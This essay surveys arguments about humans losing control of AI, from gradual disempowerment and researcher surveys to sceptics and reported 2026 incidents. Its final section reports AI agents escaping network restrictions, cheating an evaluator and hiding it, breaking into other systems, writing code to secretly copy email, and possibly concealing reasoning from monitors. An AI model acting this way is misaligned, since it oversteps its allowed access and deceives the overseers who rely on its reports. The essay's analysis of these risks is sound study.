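Most of these arguments involve a system that acts against its makers' wishes. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control even if no system ever did so. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve human beings partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly, for a less obvious reason, because these institutions need people. For example, a customer buying coffee relies on the paid work of farmers, drivers and baristas, and can afford the coffee because he is paid for his own work.

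Labour has received about 60 per cent of American national income for more than a century, and consumers' spending makes up about 70 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken this arrangement in several connected ways:

- Firms that insist on human workers, or on close human oversight, lose business to firms that hand over more authority to AI.
- As wages shrink, consumers have less influence over what the economy produces.
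- A government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them.
- Automated armies and police forces have fewer people in them who might refuse an order.
- Companies use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes each of the other changes harder to reverse.

In a mild outcome, people would be rich but have little say over the future. In a severe one, AI-run businesses would bid up the price of land and energy until people couldn't afford to live, which is very close to what Moravec expected in a completely free market.

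Butler, Warwick and Kaczynski all described people losing control by coming to depend on machines. Kulveit and colleagues add that institutions would stop depending on people. This changes what might help. In Kaczynski's account, people let machines decide because machines decide better, so people who kept their skills might still take the decisions back. In the newer account, people could keep their skills and still not be needed. Aligning each AI system wouldn't be enough either, because every system might do what its owner asked while competition among the owners produced a result none of them wanted.

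The paper also casts doubt on Moravec's pension. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the state distributes the wealth that machines produce, citizens come to depend on the state just when it no longer depends on them. They point to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments can buy loyalty and tend to be less answerable to the public. Moravec had cited Kuwait and Saudi Arabia as evidence that people could be content without working. Both readings can be correct, since people can be comfortable while having little power.

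The outcome isn't inevitable even in oil states, however. Norway grew rich on oil and remained a democracy, probably because its institutions were strong before the oil arrived. Countries that have strong institutions when AI arrives might do as well. But Norway still needs its citizens to staff its ministries, pay income tax and serve in its army, so the state still depends on them in the way the paper is concerned with.

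*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of this kind for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose their influence. This assumption needs a defence, because AI companies depend on power stations, courts, investors and public tolerance, and a society in which millions of people are losing their livelihoods may stop providing them. Kulveit and colleagues expect the pressure in each part of society to weaken resistance in the others. They admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to prevent this.

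Prevention is also difficult because there may be no one to restrain. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents rather than one. It concludes that much of the prevention effort would have to go into managing how society adopts AI and ensuring that people can meet their needs.

### From outsiders' worry to researchers' worry

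In 2000 the committee of the British AI society dismissed Warwick as a fortune-teller. In 2008 the main international society for AI, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), asked a group of leading researchers to examine fears like his. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including the chairs. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the safety of genetic engineering in 1975.

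*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reports that the panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion, a coming Singularity and any large-scale loss of control. Some members remarked that non-experts felt more urgency than people in the field did. AI researchers openly called their own progress disappointing. The group that studied long-term risks suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. It also wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, which is a large part of what safety researchers now do. The interim report doesn't give the reasons for the panel's confidence, so readers had to rely largely on the members' reputations.

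Selman's *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years later, reported that this confidence had faded among a good fraction of AI researchers. He said the main reason was that machine perception was finally starting to work. Moravec had thought perception was most of the problem, so researchers who shared his view had a good reason to revise their expectations. Horvitz's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014) traces the long-running study of that name back to the panel. Thomas Dietterich, who took part in the panel, was a senior adviser to the 2026 safety report.

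Katja Grace, who had checked Moravec's hardware forecasts, and her colleagues have run the largest surveys of AI researchers. Their 2016 survey had 352 respondents who had published at leading AI conferences, and their 2023 survey had 2,778. They asked respondents to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100 per cent probability among five long-run outcomes, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median answer for the worst outcome was 5 per cent in both years.

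The 2023 survey also asked some participants how likely it was that human inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. About 660 people answered, and their median was 10 per cent. A larger group was asked about the same outcome without the words about control, so their question covered every way AI might cause it, yet their median was only 5 per cent. The first question describes one of the possibilities covered by the second, so it can't be more likely. Either the wording affected the answers or the two groups differed by chance. Only about 15 per cent of the people invited took part, and knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone an expert in forecasting its effects. The surveys show that concern about the risk is no longer confined to outsiders, but they can't establish how large the risk is.

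In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Its brevity helped attract signatures but concealed disagreements. Someone who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a plague could sign it without believing that AI would ever escape human control.

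The warnings of 2026 were more specific. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the company and his former employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. He warned that unless companies worked longer on safeguards, AI agents acting together might seize control of the internet within a year, perhaps six months, according to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026). Joy had wanted to give up some research altogether, but Amodei asked only for slower research with more outside observers.

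Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method used to train ChatGPT and later led safety work at the American government's AI agency, gave a higher estimate in a series of lectures. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can. The people giving these warnings know more than most about unreleased systems, which is a reason to listen, but they have no data on takeovers because none has happened.

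### Those who are not persuaded

Narayanan and Kapoor, both computer scientists at Princeton, published the most developed sceptical account, *AI as Normal Technology*, in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They expect its effects to take decades, because organisations must change how they work before they benefit from an invention, and rightly move slowly where mistakes could kill people. This delay would leave time to find and fix problems.

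Narayanan and Kapoor also object to arguing from intelligence to power. They argue that people owe their power over the environment mostly to their tools and institutions, and that AI is one of those tools, so the important question is how much power people give a system. They point to familiar ways of limiting that power, such as giving each program only the access it needs, monitoring it, and building in automatic cut-offs. None of these requires solving alignment first. Brown and Duguid made a similar argument in reply to Joy, but with much less detail about how the control would work.

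Narayanan and Kapoor question how the machine in the paperclip example got so much power. They argue that a system has to prove reliable in minor tasks before people trust it with major ones. If a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

This is a good reply to stories in which a machine goes from harmless to all-powerful overnight. It is less effective against a system that behaves well only while people are watching, and Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly recognise tests. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem that developers can detect and correct. They may be right, but their case depends on companies leaving time for that work, and on customers and regulators punishing those that don't.

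Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Bengio and Hinton, disagrees with both of them. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. In their view, that wish evolved in social animals that compete for rank, and a machine won't have it unless somebody builds it in. LeCun also thinks that today's language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence because they lack an adequate model of the physical world. He wants machines that plan their actions to satisfy objectives, including safety limits.

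The point about domination is correct, and Yudkowsky made it in 2001, but Omohundro's argument doesn't need a wish to dominate. His chess robot gathers resources only in order to win. LeCun answers that sensible engineers would include safeguards in the objectives. That would work if they got the safeguards right, which is the difficulty Russell described. If LeCun's doubts about language models are correct, the problem would only arrive later, because he expects other designs to reach human-level intelligence.

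Other sceptics think the danger comes from people. Franzen says he worries more that some people will use AI to oppress, hurt and kill others than that AI will kill everyone. Both could happen, and a danger from misuse is not evidence against a danger from loss of control. But if governments have limited time and attention, it matters which danger they deal with first.

### What systems have done since 2025

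Sceptics can no longer say that worrying behaviour appears only in experiments designed to bring it out. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that should have been separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, which draws on disclosures by both companies and an independent investigation by METR.

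In a technical report quoted by the Hindustan Times, OpenAI described the agents' actions as an unintended by-product of trying to solve the tests. The panel's members gave more weight to the pattern of the agents' behaviour. They argued that a system that makes random mistakes gets safer as it becomes more competent, but that greater competence can make matters worse when a system's actions consistently serve a goal its developers didn't assign. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* explains this risk with extracts from the panel's brief. The agents' goal was to do well on the tests by cheating, and escaping the test environment was a means to that end.

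This is the best evidence so far for Omohundro's argument, because the agents gained access to computers that were unrelated to the task, except that access might help them complete it. The argument also predicts that this can happen when the goal is trivial, as it was here. In Common Dreams' *The Gordian Knot of AI Alignment*, the journalist Fareed Zakaria observes that developers had trained the models to be persistent, collaborative and resourceful, which are all desirable traits in a worker.

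The incident is limited as evidence, however. The agents were taking tests of their ability to break into computers, so it is less surprising that they broke into some than it would be for a system built to write letters. They were also helped by ordinary faults that the panel found in network isolation, password handling, monitoring and the company's response, any of which a conventional security team might have prevented. Most importantly, people did stop the agents. *AI会否失控毁灭人类？* ("Will AI escape control and destroy humanity?"), an article in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, points out that a system that carries out a single break-in is still far from one that can hold resources for a long time and prevent people from intervening.

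Christiano thinks the events followed nearly the same course as an attempted takeover, but that two important steps were missing, because the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles and didn't aim to take over completely. A sceptic could say that these two steps are most of what makes a takeover. Christiano would reply that developers hadn't planned the earlier steps either, so they can't be sure that training will never produce the last two.

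Much of the remaining disagreement is about how to describe the agents. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects that the word "rogue" treats software as a person and obscures more important issues. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* sees little evidence that the agents acted "of their own volition", though it accepts that software can do terrible damage without autonomy or self-awareness. Safety researchers could agree with all of this, because a claim that an agent pursued a goal can simply mean that its actions worked together to produce a particular result. Engineers can check that without deciding whether the agent wanted anything.

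Anthropic said in July that three of its models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspected that part of the model's safety training might have caused this. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relays an Axios report in which unnamed sources said that some unreleased models showed signs of hiding their reasoning from human monitors. If true, this would weaken one of the main ways of checking on the models, but nobody outside the companies can verify the claim.

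These cases make it harder to argue that AI systems will do only what their developers intend. They don't show how often such behaviour occurs, because nobody has published a count of the runs in which nothing went wrong, and companies choose what to disclose. The UN panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen, and refused to treat that uncertainty as a sign of safety. After the July incident, OpenAI isolated the models involved, paused some training and strengthened its network isolation and monitoring. METR's investigation did not test whether these measures work.
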